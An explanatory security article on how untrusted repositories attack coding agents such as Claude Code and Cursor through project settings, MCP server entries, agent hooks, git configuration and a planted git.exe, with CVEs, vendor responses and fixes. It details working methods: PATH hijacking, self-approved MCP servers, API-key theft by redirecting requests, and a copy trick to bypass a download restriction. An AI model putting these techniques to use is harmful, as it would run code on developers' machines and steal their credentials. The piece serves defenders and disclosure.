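# How untrusted repositories attack coding agents through configuration files and git hooks

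## How opening a repository can run someone else's code

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to read and edit files and run commands on a codebase. Widely used examples are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and the editor Cursor. The folder an agent has open is its workspace. It is usually a repository, which is a project whose files and history are managed by the version-control program git. Most agents read the developer's own settings, the employer's settings and project settings, which are configuration files in the repository that let a team share the same setup. Some of these files name a program, which the agent then starts. Whoever controls the repository can therefore choose a program that will run on another person's computer, or on a build server, when someone opens the project there.

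### What an agent does before the first request

A coding agent goes through many steps between launch and the user's first request. These steps are similar across products, though their order varies.

The agent identifies the project folder and gathers the settings that apply there. According to Claude Code's October 2026 documentation, a value in the repository's settings file overrides the same value in the developer's home directory. Only the employer's settings, the command line and a personal file for that project override the repository's file. The agent also loads text files of instructions, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, into the model's context so that the model can follow the team's conventions.

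An MCP server gives an agent extra tools, such as access to a database, through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. Some servers run elsewhere on the network, but a local one is an ordinary process that the agent starts on the developer's machine. An attacker only needs that process to start. In a test with Codex in Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026), the server process ran as soon as the trusted project opened, without anyone using the server's tools. Claude Code and Codex also support agent hooks, which are commands that the agent runs at fixed points in its session. A team might use one to reformat each file after an edit, but a hook can also run when the session starts.

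The agent also runs git to learn the current branch and which files have changed. The status line in Codeep, a smaller coding agent, runs `git status` whenever a project opens, according to the developer's release notes for *v3.4.1* (2026). Claude Code gathers similar information. For *Caught in the Hook* (2026), Donenfeld and Vanunu of the security firm Check Point intercepted its traffic to Anthropic's servers and found file names and recent commit messages in the opening requests.

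The software around the language model launches these servers and hooks itself, without involving the model. Much of the worry about agents concerns prompt injection, in which hostile text steers a model into doing what an attacker wants. Better training can make a model harder to steer, but it can't prevent these launches. Datadog Security Labs found two ways to run code at startup, one in Codex and one in Claude Code, and neither needed a reply from the model or a developer's approval of a command.

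### Three kinds of file

Some repository files contain commands that developer tools run. For example, an entry for a local MCP server in `.mcp.json` gives the command that starts the server. In Microsoft's editor Visual Studio Code (VS Code), `.vscode/tasks.json` lists commands too, and a task can be set to run when the folder opens. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code*, published in June 2026, covers such files for VS Code, Cursor, Claude Code and Gemini CLI, and for the package managers npm, Composer and Bundler. Some of the commands run when a developer installs dependencies or runs tests, and others run when the folder opens or an agent session starts.

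Other files change what needs approval. `.claude/settings.json` can hold allow rules, each of which lets Claude Code take some action, such as running a particular command, without asking the developer first. An allow rule doesn't start the action itself, so it matters only if Claude Code tries to take that action later in the session.

`CLAUDE.md` is prose addressed to the model, and it has no effect unless the model acts on it. An attack through an instruction file is therefore less certain to work than one through `.mcp.json`, and it can fail on one attempt and succeed on the next.

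A single file can belong to more than one kind. `.claude/settings.json` can also define agent hooks, which name programs to run, and set environment variables, which are named values that every program in the session inherits. Datadog Security Labs used one of these variables, `PATH`, which lists the folders where the operating system looks for programs, and put a folder from the repository first. When Claude Code made its usual call to git at startup, it ran a script named `git` from that folder. The script then called the real git, so the session continued as normal. A reviewer would have found no hooks in the settings file, nor anything else that looked like a command. Donenfeld and Vanunu also point out that developers seldom review such files closely because they think of them as metadata.

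### Git's own configuration

Git also has project-level settings, which are older and less visible than the agents'. In an ordinary repository, git keeps its data in a hidden folder named `.git`. Most of that data is history, but the file `.git/config` holds options for that one repository. Many of these options name a program for git to run, such as one to compare two versions of a file, open a network connection or supply a password. The setting `core.fsmonitor` names a program that git runs even during a plain `git status`. In September 2026, Codeep's developer set out to neutralise every option of this sort and listed about twenty settings and groups of settings.

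A git hook is a script that git runs at a fixed point, such as before a commit or after switching branches. Agent hooks do a similar job but are unrelated. Git hooks are traditionally stored in `.git/hooks`, and according to Git's documentation, git ignores any hook file without the executable bit, which marks a file as a program on Unix-like systems. Since version 2.54, released in April 2026, a hook can also be defined in a few lines of configuration, including the repository's local configuration, according to GitHub's *Highlights from Git 2.54* (2026). A hostile `.git/config` can therefore set up a hook without any script in the hooks folder.

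Git's developers regard all this as intended behaviour. The security section of Git's manual (version 2.53, February 2026) warns against running git inside a `.git` folder from an untrusted source, because the commands in its configuration and hooks will run as usual. The security researcher justinsteven took much the same view in 2022 in *Git honours embedded bare repos, and exploitation via core.fsmonitor*. He added that if someone can trick another program into running git on a hostile `.git` folder, the flaw is arguably in that program, a distinction that still matters for coding agents. Some makers of such programs disagreed and told him that git itself should be safe to run anywhere.

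As its one general check, Git by default refuses to work in a repository that belongs to a different user account. This protects people who share a computer, but it doesn't protect a developer who unpacks an untrusted repository from an archive, because the unpacked files belong to that developer.

A bare repository holds only git's own data, with no checked-out files, and servers commonly store projects in this form. Its configuration and hooks are directly in its top folder instead of inside a folder named `.git`. Git blocks anyone from committing a folder named `.git` into a project, but it doesn't block the contents of a bare repository, which look like ordinary files, so an attacker can hide one in a subfolder. According to justinsteven, running `git status` is safe at the top of such a project but dangerous in the subfolder, where git finds the hidden repository and applies its configuration.

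Since Git 2.38 (October 2022), users have been able to switch this discovery off by setting `safe.bareRepository` to "explicit". The documented default, "all", leaves it on. In April 2026, the Git developer Schindelin (2026, *safe.bareRepository*) submitted a patch to make "explicit" the default from Git 3.0, which has not yet been released. On 2 December, Nesbitt (2026, *This Week in Source Control*) reported a first preview of version 2.98, which its release notes place two releases before the 2.x line ends.

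 Two more releases should follow it before 3.0 arrives, and until then each user has to turn the protection on.

### One hostile project, three deliveries

Suppose an attacker prepares a project that contains every trap described so far. `.claude/settings.json`, `.mcp.json` and `.vscode/tasks.json` name programs to run, `CLAUDE.md` contains instructions for the model, and a subfolder contains a hidden bare repository. On the attacker's disk, `.git/config` also names a program to run, and `.git/hooks` contains an active script. Which of these files reach the victim depends on how the project is delivered.

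A clone copies the project's history and files from a server. It does not copy the sender's configuration or hooks, because Git creates a new `.git` folder with a new configuration on the victim's machine. A pull adds new commits to an existing clone and also leaves the victim's configuration and hooks unchanged. A zip archive of the whole folder contains everything in it, including the sender's configuration and hooks.

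| What the victim receives | Clone | Pull into an existing clone | Zip of the whole folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed project settings (`.claude/settings.json`, `.vscode/tasks.json`, `.mcp.json`) | Yes | Yes, including changes to earlier versions | Yes |
| Committed instruction files (`CLAUDE.md`, `AGENTS.md`) | Yes | Yes, including changes | Yes |
| Bare repository committed in a subfolder | Yes | Yes | Yes |
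| Sender's `.git/config` | No, git writes a new one | No, the victim's own stays | Yes |
| Sender's active git hooks | No | No | Yes |

The zip that GitHub offers for download leaves out the `.git` folder, so the danger comes from archives that people make from a working copy. Shared drives, sync folders and USB sticks have the same effect, according to the security firm Manifold Security, quoted in Expert Insights' *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack*. Colleagues and consultants often share projects in these ways. In a 2020 reply on git's mailing list to a question about exchanging repositories as archives, git developer Jeff King called running git in an untrusted one "absolutely not safe". Git's manual recommends cloning the suspect folder with `--no-local` and working in the clone, though the developers add that even this carries some risk.

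A pull is also dangerous, because the developer answered the question about trusting the folder when first opening it, perhaps months before the new files arrived. Claude Code watches its settings files and applies most edits to the running session, including edits to permissions and agent hooks. By August 2026, Codex recorded a fingerprint of each command hook's definition and skipped any new or altered hook until the user had reviewed it, except for hooks managed by an employer. But the fingerprint covers only the definition, as Datadog Security Labs notes. If the definition points to a script in the repository, a later pull can change the script without triggering a new review.

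The "No" entries for a clone hold only while git works as designed. On 10 November 2026 the git project released fixes for six vulnerabilities, which Newren (2026) described on GitHub's blog in *Git security vulnerabilities announced*. One of them let a malicious repository run code during a recursive clone, which also fetches repositories nested inside the project, according to *Git fixes six vulnerabilities, including code execution during recursive clones* (Pogorelec, 2026). Git's developers treat code execution during a clone as a bug and fix it, but they have no plan to stop git from applying a `.git/config` that came out of an archive.

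### Attackers and what they can reach

An attacker with no special access can publish a repository and give someone a reason to open it. Datadog Security Labs gives the examples of a take-home exercise for a job interview, an open-source project that needs debugging and a sample application from a new vendor. The attacker can also target an existing project by submitting a pull request, a proposed change that anyone can usually send to a public project. Donenfeld and Vanunu observe that a hostile settings file is hard to spot among genuine code changes. A maintainer who checks out the proposed branch to try it, or a build server that runs an agent on it, opens the attacker's version of the settings. A hostile employee, or an attacker using a maintainer's stolen account, can skip the review and reach everyone who pulls the changes.

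The program runs with the developer's permissions unless something restricts it, so it can read other projects on the disk and the keys and tokens stored there. The credential stealer that SafeDep found behind the Miasma worm of 2026 searched for secrets for Amazon, Microsoft and Google cloud services, the secret store Vault, the server-management system Kubernetes, npm and GitHub. An attacker who steals an npm or GitHub token with publishing rights can plant hostile files in the victim's projects and so reach the people who use them.

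The agent's own API key, which it uses to call the model, is also worth stealing. A thief can run up charges on the victim's account, and Donenfeld and Vanunu found that a stolen key could also give access to a team's files. Anthropic lets teams group their keys into a workspace (not the folder an agent has open) with shared file storage, where any key in the group can add or delete files. Donenfeld and Vanunu couldn't download a file that a user had uploaded, but when they asked Claude to copy it with its code-execution tool, they could download the copy.

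### Trust prompt, approval prompt, sandbox

Agents and editors have three main protections against all this.

When someone first opens a folder, the trust prompt asks whether they trust its contents. In VS Code, answering "no" opens the folder in Restricted Mode, which, according to Visual Studio Code's *Workspace Trust*, disables or limits AI agents, the terminal, tasks, debugging, workspace settings and extensions. Answering "yes" can also approve the MCP servers in the project's configuration, with no separate decision. Claude Code does not apply the repository's allow rules or most of its environment variables until the user trusts the folder. Rules that forbid an action or require the user's approval first apply immediately, since they can only make the session stricter.

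An approval prompt comes later and covers one action, such as running a command the model has proposed. It depends on the developer's attention, which declines over a long session. Visual Studio Code's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* lists this fatigue among the reasons not to rely on approvals alone. Another is that rules for approving commands automatically depend on a command's text, which doesn't reliably show what the command will do.

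A sandbox is a set of operating-system limits on which files, programs and network addresses the agent's commands can reach. The limits apply even when nobody is paying attention, but only to the processes the sandbox covers. In VS Code's Copilot sessions, it covers shell commands and any processes they start. It covers MCP servers only if the user has configured it to, and it does not cover the agent's built-in file tools. By default, turning it on does not block outgoing network connections.

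Different protections apply to each trap in the example project. The trust prompt is almost the only protection against a hostile `.mcp.json`, because the server starts without the model proposing a command for the user to approve, and the sandbox may not cover it. The trust prompt does little against a hostile `CLAUDE.md` once the user has accepted it, but the model still has to propose something harmful, which the approval prompt and the sandbox can each still block. Allow rules in `.claude/settings.json` remove the approval prompt, leaving the sandbox. A `.git/config` from an archive takes effect as soon as the agent runs git, so the outcome depends on whether the agent waits for the user to answer the trust prompt before running git.

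Protection therefore depends mostly on the trust prompt, which is hard for users to answer well. Visual Studio Code's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* recommends opening unfamiliar projects in Restricted Mode and checking tasks, hooks and MCP commands before trusting the project. Datadog Security Labs is more pessimistic about such checks, because an attacker needs only one hiding place that the reviewer misses. It advises treating a "yes" to the prompt as equivalent to running the project's setup script, and opening unfamiliar projects in a disposable environment without sensitive credentials.

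### CVE numbers and CVSS scores

Most of the flaws in the following cases have a CVE number, such as CVE-2024-32465. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public catalogue that labels each entry with a year and a serial number. The number identifies the flaw but doesn't indicate how serious it is. Some flaws have an identifier beginning with GHSA, from GitHub's own advisory system, either alongside a CVE number or instead of one.

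CVE-2024-32465 concerns git repositories that arrive as archives. Vulners' *NVD:CVE 2024 32465* warns that a zip file with a full copy of a repository may have hooks configured to run, and lists the fixes as git 2.45.1 and updates to six older release lines, all from May 2024. Vulners' *RH:CVE 2024 32465* gives the vulnerability a score of 8.1 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10 and counts 7.0 to 8.9 as high and 9.0 or above as critical. The potential damage to secrecy, integrity and availability is rated high, and the attacker needs no account on the victim's machine. The score is not higher because the hostile files must already be on that machine and the attack is complicated to carry out.

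CVSS measures how bad an attack would be, but not how likely one is. The same entry lists a separate estimate of that likelihood from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which is 0.0004, or four in ten thousand. CVSS scores can also differ between organisations because each one judges the components itself.

A missing CVE number is weak evidence of safety, because a vendor may never request one for behaviour it considers intended. The programs that justinsteven examined in 2021 and 2022 all ran git automatically in folders that might be hostile. VS Code's developers treated this as a vulnerability, CVE-2021-43891, and from version 1.63.1 (December 2021) the editor didn't run git until the user trusted the folder. JetBrains did the same for its editors under CVE-2022-24345. GitHub's editor Atom had the same weakness, but its developers reportedly had no plans to fix it.

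## Cursor: code that runs on opening a folder, with no trust prompt

Cursor, an editor with a built-in coding agent, is a modified copy of VS Code. Its maker, Anysphere, kept VS Code's trust feature but ships it switched off, so developers don't see the trust prompt by default. A repository could therefore start a program on a developer's machine as soon as the developer opened the folder.

### Tasks that start with the folder

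The tasks in a project's `.vscode/tasks.json` are mostly routine commands, such as building the project or running its tests, that run when someone picks them from a menu. But a task with `runOn` set to `folderOpen` starts automatically when someone opens the folder. This is useful for a program that should keep running in the background, such as one that rebuilds the code after every edit.

Some developers depend on these tasks. In October 2025 a Cursor user filed a bug report, *runOn folderOpen tasks are not executed on startup*, because the tasks didn't run when Cursor reopened a folder at launch. According to the reply on Cursor's forum, this is a known issue, and Cursor handles launching the editor differently from opening a folder in a running window.

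The editor does not limit what the command does, and real attackers have used folder-open tasks in the Miasma worm and in fake job interviews. Attackers can also plant a task file through a separate vulnerability. According to The Hacker News (2026), a flaw in how the agent in Amazon's Kiro editor wrote files let an attacker plant a `tasks.json` that ran when the folder opened. Amazon fixed the flaw, CVE-2026-10591, in Kiro 0.11.

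### What Restricted Mode blocks

Before 2021, VS Code and its extensions dealt with such dangers one at a time. The Jupyter notebook extension and the code checker ESLint each had their own warning, with slightly different wording. Chris Dias of the Visual Studio Code team called this a game of Whack-a-Mole. Version 1.57 introduced Workspace Trust, a single prompt for the whole folder that asks whether the user trusts its authors. The editor leaves the judgement to the user because it can't determine whether code is malicious or where it came from.

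In Restricted Mode a developer can still read and edit files. If they try to run tasks, or even list them, VS Code asks again whether they trust the folder. The terminal stays closed, because a shell can execute code from the folder as it starts. VS Code also ignores project settings that could point to a malicious program in the repository, and it disables extensions whose authors haven't declared them safe for this mode. The main gap, according to Visual Studio Code's documentation, is that a malicious extension can ignore the restrictions.

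The team had first tried a less intrusive design, in which new folders opened in Restricted Mode and a small notification offered to lift it. In tests, people overlooked the notification, assumed they had broken the editor and spent their time troubleshooting. The team then switched to a large dialog that appeared as soon as a folder opened. By default, a new folder now opens in Restricted Mode with a banner across the top and no dialog, which is closer to the abandoned design. Overlooking the banner is inconvenient but safe, because the tasks stay off until someone trusts the folder.

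VS Code 1.109 turned the `task.allowAutomaticTasks` setting off by default, according to Visual Studio Code's *January 2026 (version 1.109)* (2026). A folder-open task now runs only if the user has both turned that setting on and trusted the folder.

### The same file in Cursor

Oasis Security's *Open Repo, Get Pwned (Cursor RCE)* (10 September 2025) reported that, under Cursor's default settings, a repository's folder-open task runs as soon as a developer opens the folder, with the developer's permissions and without a prompt. In VS Code, the same task does not run until the user trusts the folder. Oasis published a harmless example so that others could check the finding.

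Cursor's task system was working as designed. Before version 1.57, VS Code had no general trust prompt, and it still behaves that way when Workspace Trust is off. Cursor had kept this older behaviour for all its users.

The risk was known by November 2023, when someone raised it in a GitHub issue. The maintainer replied that Workspace Trust was off by default and that users could enable it. *Cursor's Magic Comes with a Catch*, published by the security firm Imperva in September 2024, demonstrated a different way for a repository to run code. It used the VS Code setting `php.validate.executablePath`, which specifies the program that checks PHP files for errors. Imperva's example repository contained a settings file that pointed to the repository's own script, and Cursor ran the script when the user viewed a PHP file. VS Code applies that setting only in trusted folders. Imperva wrote to Cursor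 but had received no answer by the time it published.

Cursor didn't show a trust prompt by default. Much of the debate about these prompts concerns their wording and whether people read them, and neither could have made a difference here. A cautious developer who would have refused to trust a stranger's repository was as exposed as a careless one, unless they had already turned the prompt on in settings.

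### Why Cursor leaves it off

Cursor told Oasis that Workspace Trust disables AI and other features, according to Help Net Security's *Default Cursor setting can be exploited to run malicious code* (2025). The company promised guidance on enabling it but did not promise to change the default. By October 2025, Cursor had explained in its documentation that restricted mode "breaks AI and other features our users typically use Cursor for". It recommended other tools, such as a basic text editor, for untrusted repositories.

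VS Code's Restricted Mode disables agents too, but people usually open Cursor to use the agent, so losing it matters more there. Microsoft's tests suggest that many people would think a disabled agent was broken. They would probably trust the folder just to get the agent back, and the prompt would then not protect them. Cursor's separate command-line agent does have a trust prompt, and one user has already asked for a way around it in *--trust for interactive cursor-agent (or auto-trust new workspaces in CLI)*, because accepting it in folder after folder was a nuisance.

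Even so, the advice to use a text editor only helps developers who already suspect the repository and know that opening it in Cursor can run code. Cursor's default mostly harms developers who do neither.

The trade-off is also narrower than Cursor's answer implied, because stopping folder-open tasks doesn't require switching off the agent. Oasis recommended turning off automatic tasks as a separate step, and VS Code later made that the default while leaving agents available in trusted folders. This wouldn't have stopped Imperva's attack, which used an ordinary project setting, but an editor could also hold back such settings without disabling everything else. In December 2025, the editor Zed (2025) announced a trust mechanism that focuses on project settings, MCP servers and language servers, which are helper programs that analyse code. Cursor could ask the user about that configuration and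 let the agent read the code in the meantime. The agent would still be open to prompt injection from the files it read, which is why VS Code also disables agents in untrusted folders, but its commands would go through the approval prompt.

Cursor has not changed the default. In September 2026, Cursor's *Agent Security* still described workspace trust as "disabled by default" and recommended a text editor for opening untrusted repositories. Oasis still listed the default configuration as affected after updating its page in May 2026. It is less clear whether Cursor has inherited VS Code's newer default for automatic tasks, which Cursor's security documentation doesn't mention. To avoid relying on that default, users can turn off automatic tasks themselves as well as enabling Workspace Trust. Employers can enforce Workspace Trust on the machines they manage.

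### A planted git.exe

Ten months after the Oasis report, the security firm Mindgard published an attack that needed no configuration file. Mindgard's *Cursor 0day* (14 July 2026) reports that Cursor on Windows ran any file named `git.exe` in a repository's top folder.

Cursor runs git when a project loads, to find the repository's root. Its mistake was calling git by its bare name instead of its full path, which left Windows to search for the program. Windows looks in the current folder before the folders listed in `PATH`, where the real git normally is. If the current folder is a freshly cloned repository, Windows may find the attacker's file first. The attacker only had to give that file the right name, whereas Datadog Security Labs had to change `PATH` through a settings file to make Claude Code run a fake git.

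Mindgard demonstrated the attack with a copy of the Windows Calculator renamed to `git.exe`. Calculator windows kept appearing while the project was open because Cursor called `git.exe` at intervals. It isn't certain whether Windows or Cursor itself searched the workspace and found the file, but Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, told The Hacker News that he thought Windows was more likely. He was more confident that VS Code doesn't behave this way and that Cursor introduced the problem after forking it.

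Git Credential Manager Core, which stores passwords for git, had the same weakness in 2020 (CVE-2020-26233). During a recursive clone, it could run a `git.exe` from the top of the new repository instead of the real program. Version 2.0.289 fixed it. Mindgard's later post, *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?*, lists several other git tools whose developers have fixed variations of the flaw. The usual fix is to call git by a full path from a trusted location and exclude the workspace from the search for the executable.

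In June 2026 the security firm Cymulate reported that GitHub's Copilot CLI, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex desktop app also ran a planted `git.exe`. GitHub paid a bounty but later downgraded the report to low severity, and Google accepted its report as valid. Neither company had released a fix by the time Cymulate published. OpenAI rejected the report, arguing that anyone able to replace `git.exe` already has access to the system. But the attack doesn't replace the installed git, and the victim puts the planted `git.exe` on the disk by cloning the repository.

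### Seven months from report to disclosure

Mindgard found the flaw on 15 December 2025 and emailed Cursor the same day. Cursor's head of security replied a month later to say that an automated invitation to the company's bug bounty programme had failed. Mindgard then submitted the report through HackerOne, the platform that runs the programme. The report was closed as out of scope the next day. After Mindgard objected, HackerOne staff reproduced the attack and reopened the report, and on 20 January HackerOne confirmed that Cursor had the details. Mindgard asked for news several times between February and April but got no substantive reply. During those months Cursor did publish an advisory for CVE-2026-26268, a flaw involving git hooks hidden in a repository. In June Mindgard told HackerOne that it intended to publish.

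Cursor responded the day after publication in a forum post, *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* (2026). It apologised for not keeping Mindgard informed but maintained that the report was out of scope. Under what it calls a shared responsibility model, customers decide which repositories to open, and flaws that depend on malicious content already being in the repository generally don't qualify for the bounty. Cursor also described the practical risk as limited, since the attack works only on Windows and only with a file of exactly that name in the top folder. Mac and Linux users are therefore unaffected, but the filename requirement doesn't hinder an attacker, who chooses the names of the files in the repository.

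Cursor offered Workspace Trust as protection for people who work with potentially malicious repositories. Mindgard replied that the feature is off by default and that Cursor hadn't shown it would stop this attack, in which Cursor calls git while the project is still loading. Mindgard hadn't tested this either, but its doubt is reasonable because Cymulate had found that Copilot CLI ran the planted file before its trust prompt appeared.

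### The fix

Cursor has since fixed the flaw in the editor. According to an August 2026 update to Cursor's statement, the editor now does its own search for git, calls it by a verified full path, and rejects any git executable inside the open folder. Users need version 3.13.25 or later to get the fix.

Customers had trouble finding out whether the flaw had been fixed. Mindgard ran its last test on 30 April, using version 3.2.16, and the current release was 3.11 by the time it published. Press reports quoted a Cursor spokesperson as saying that the company had addressed the issue on 13 July, a day before the disclosure, but Cursor's first statement didn't mention a fix. One customer wrote in the thread *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry* that their security team had suspended use of Cursor and couldn't find official confirmation that it was safe again. Their own tests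 suggested that a recent version no longer ran the planted file. A Cursor employee later confirmed in the thread that the company had changed how the editor locates git, and said it would work on how it announces such fixes.

The security company VulnCheck assigned the flaw CVE-2026-63093 three days after Mindgard's disclosure. VulnCheck's *Cursor for Windows 3.2.16 RCE via Malicious git.exe in Workspace* (2026) rates it high severity, with scores of 8.8 under CVSS 3.1 and 8.7 under CVSS 4.0. The record, last updated in July, lists only version 3.2.16 as affected and doesn't list a fixed version, so users have to look on Cursor's forum for the version to install.

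Cursor's statement covers only the editor. Cymulate had also reported the planted-file problem in the command-line agent, but Cursor closed that report after eight days, saying that findings that need a malicious program in the folder "lack an attack vector". Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification* (2026) also reports that, until a build released on 23 July 2026, a repository's setup file for separate working copies could run commands before the command-line agent's trust prompt appeared.

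## Claude Code: project settings that took effect before the user agreed

Unlike Cursor, Claude Code showed a trust prompt by default. Between July and October 2025, Donenfeld and Vanunu told its maker, Anthropic, about three ways the prompt failed. All three involved files that anyone with commit access to a repository can edit. In one case, the user answered the prompt but couldn't have known from its wording what they were agreeing to. In the other two, Claude Code acted on the repository's settings while the prompt was still on screen. Anthropic had fixed all three by the time Check Point published the details on 25 February 2026.

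### Agent hooks and an unclear question

Anthropic had only recently added agent hooks when the two researchers began their work. A model doesn't reliably do the same thing every time, so a team that wants to protect its production files can have a hook check every edit, regardless of what the model does. Anyone who clones a project also gets the hooks in its `.claude/settings.json`, even if the project belongs to a stranger.

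Donenfeld and Vanunu wrote a hook that opened the Calculator on `SessionStart`, an event that Claude Code triggers as it launches. When they ran `claude` in the folder, they saw a prompt to confirm that they trusted the files there, with a note that Claude Code might execute files "with your permission". They took this to mean that they would have to approve the hook separately, as users do when the model tries to run a shell command. But the Calculator opened as soon as they chose "Yes, proceed". They also used a hook to get a remote command line on the victim's machine while the session looked completely normal.

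In Check Point's test, the hook's command ran only after someone accepted the prompt, although the company's shorter account for a wider audience described a malicious repository that could trigger the command with no interaction beyond launching the project. A developer who distrusted the repository could have refused, an option Cursor's users did not have. The people at risk were those who trusted a project enough to look through it with Claude Code and expected approval prompts to catch anything worse.

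Anthropic acknowledged in its advisory, GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6, that the prompt hadn't properly explained what "yes" allowed (reproduced in GitLab's *Claude Code Vulnerable to Arbitrary Code Execution Due to Insufficient Startup Warning*, 2025). It fixed this in version 1.0.87 (August 2025) with a clearer warning, but hooks could still run after a "yes" without their own approval prompt. Anthropic told the researchers that it planned to add finer controls in the following months.

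The flaw's CVSS score of 8.8 measures what a hostile hook could do to someone who agreed to the dialog. Anthropic fixed the flaw by rewriting the dialog, which gave people a better chance of refusing but didn't change what a hook could do if they agreed.

### A project that approved its own MCP servers

Users now saw an explicit warning that Claude Code might execute commands in `.mcp.json`. Donenfeld and Vanunu thought this would make it much harder to talk someone into opening a malicious project, so they looked for a way to run a command without any consent.

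Claude Code normally asks before it starts a project's MCP servers, but two settings can approve them in advance. `enableAllProjectMcpServers` approves every server in the project's `.mcp.json`, and `enabledMcpjsonServers` approves particular servers by name. When a user approves servers in the dialog, Claude Code saves these settings in that user's personal file for the project so that it doesn't have to ask again. But it also accepted them from the shared `.claude/settings.json`. This let a new colleague clone a project and have its database or GitHub tools working immediately, but it also let an attacker define a server in `.mcp.json` and approve it on the user's behalf in `.claude/settings.json`.

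The researchers tried this with a fake server whose start command opened the Calculator. The Calculator appeared on top of the trust prompt before they could have read it. Claude Code had already started the project's servers, so refusing would have made no difference.

Since version 1.0.111 (September 2025), Claude Code has waited for the user's approval before starting these servers, whatever the repository's settings contain. According to Anthropic's settings reference, as of November 2026 Claude Code ignores both settings in the shared project file until the user accepts the trust prompt. It still applies them when they come from the user's own settings, the employer's settings or the command line, none of which a repository can change. Once the user accepts, the repository's approvals take effect again. Adversa AI's *TrustFall* is about this behaviour.

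This flaw is CVE-2025-59536, with a severity of 8.7. CVE Program's *Claude Code's startup trust dialog could lead to Command Execution attack* (2025) attributes it to a bug in the startup trust dialog and doesn't mention MCP servers or either setting. That was enough for users whose copy of Claude Code had updated itself, because they already had the fix. But a security team that wanted to check its repositories for signs of an attack couldn't learn what to search for from the official record, and Check Point didn't publish the details for nearly five months. The vagueness also kept the method from attackers, which may well have been worth the inconvenience.

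### API requests to an address in the project's settings

A project's settings can define environment variables, including `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL`, which holds the address where Claude Code sends its API requests. This address is normally Anthropic's.

Donenfeld and Vanunu first used this variable in their research to see what Claude Code was sending. They pointed it at mitmproxy, a program that records web traffic, on their own machine. Claude Code sent several requests while preparing the session, before they had responded to the trust prompt, and every request contained their full API key in plain text. An attacker only had to replace the local address with that of their own server and wait for someone to clone the repository and run `claude`.

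In this attack, the repository supplies an address, and Claude Code sends requests to it without running any program from the repository. A reviewer looking for suspicious commands would therefore find none. A sandbox around the model's shell commands wouldn't have helped either, because Claude Code sent the requests itself.

Anthropic fixed the flaw, CVE-2026-21852, by delaying all API requests until the user confirms trust. CVE Program's *Claude Code Leaks Data via Malicious Environment Configuration Before Trust Confirmation* (2026) lists 2.0.65 as the first fixed version. The researchers describe only a change in timing, and Claude Code still applies most of a project's environment variables once the user trusts the folder. Someone who agrees without reading the settings file may therefore still send their API key to an address a stranger chose.

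### From one key to a team's files

The CVE Program scores the leak at 5.3 (medium) under CVSS 4.0, which rates damage to the vulnerable program separately from damage to other systems. Assessors rated the damage to Claude Code as low and the damage to other systems as none. The researchers' experiment with a key suggests that the second rating is too low.

Someone who steals a key can access the whole team's shared storage just as the victim's colleagues can, because uploaded files belong to the team's group of keys, not to the key that uploaded them.

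Donenfeld and Vanunu thought Anthropic's ban on downloading uploaded files was a design choice rather than a security measure, because a person who uploads a file normally has the original. An attacker who doesn't have the original can get around the ban by copying the file with the code-execution tool, since the copy counts as Claude's output and can be downloaded. The researchers compared their copy with the original and found the two identical.

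A thief could also plant altered files for colleagues to work with, or fill up the 100 gigabytes of storage. These risks apply to files the team had uploaded to Anthropic, not to source code on other developers' computers. For a team that stores nothing there, the main loss would be the bill for the thief's use of the model.

The researchers contrast this flaw with the two that ran code, which compromised a single developer's machine. But a program running with the developer's permissions can usually find the API key too, so the contrast is weaker than it sounds. Stealing the key through a redirected request is harder to notice, because nothing unusual runs on the victim's computer. Updating Claude Code doesn't make a stolen key useless, so the owner still has to revoke it.

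Official records show no sign that anyone had exploited either of the two flaws with CVE numbers by the time of publication. The US cybersecurity agency CISA, which adds its own assessments to CVE records, marked exploitation as "none" for both on the day each record appeared. It judged that attackers could automate the key theft but not the MCP attack.

### From report to patch

The dates below come from Donenfeld and Vanunu, and the version numbers from the official advisories and CVE records.

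| Finding | Reported | Fixed | Advisory published | First fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent hooks after an unclear prompt (GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6) | 21 July 2025 | 26 August 2025 | 29 August 2025 | 1.0.87 |
| MCP servers approved by the project (CVE-2025-59536) | 3 September 2025 | 22 September 2025 | 3 October 2025 | 1.0.111 |
| API requests to the project's address (CVE-2026-21852) | 28 October 2025 | 28 December 2025 | 21 January 2026 | 2.0.65 |

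GitLab dates the hooks advisory to 3 September, five days later than the researchers do, possibly because it added the advisory to its database late. The difference doesn't affect anyone's exposure, since both dates fall after the fix. The December date in the last row is a bigger problem because it conflicts with another security company's account of a later release.

### A script that supplies the API key

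In *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI*, Nizry describes more commands that Claude Code ran before the trust prompt. Nizry works for Sonar, a company that makes code-analysis tools, and published the findings in April 2026, about four months after Anthropic had fixed the flaws.

One was in the `apiKeyHelper` setting, which names a script that gives Claude Code an API key, so that users can fetch the key when needed instead of storing it in a file. Claude Code passed the setting's value to a shell at startup to get a key for the session. Because a project's settings override the user's, a repository could supply its own command, which didn't have to produce a key, and Nizry's example opened the Calculator instead.

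Certain agent hooks also ran before the user agreed. Nizry learned this from Anthropic's advisory and gives an example attached to `SubagentStop`, an event named after the end of a subagent's work. Check Point's hook ran only after the user answered "yes", but these hooks ran before the user could respond to the warning, so Anthropic's clearer warning of August 2025 did not protect against them.

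Version 2.0.71 fixed both problems, which Nizry says Anthropic had patched by 16 December 2025. The fix for the redirected API requests came in an earlier release, 2.0.65, so it can't have first shipped on 28 December. Anthropic may have confirmed the fix to Check Point that day. If so, users had the patch within seven weeks of the report, rather than after two months.

The order of the releases also matters to anyone who updates by hand, because the CVE Program advises updating to 2.0.65 or the latest version, and 2.0.65 lacks a later fix. Version 2.0.65 no longer leaked the key through an early request, but a repository could still use `apiKeyHelper` to run a script that could have looked for the key itself. Version 2.0.71 is the first to contain all the fixes described so far.

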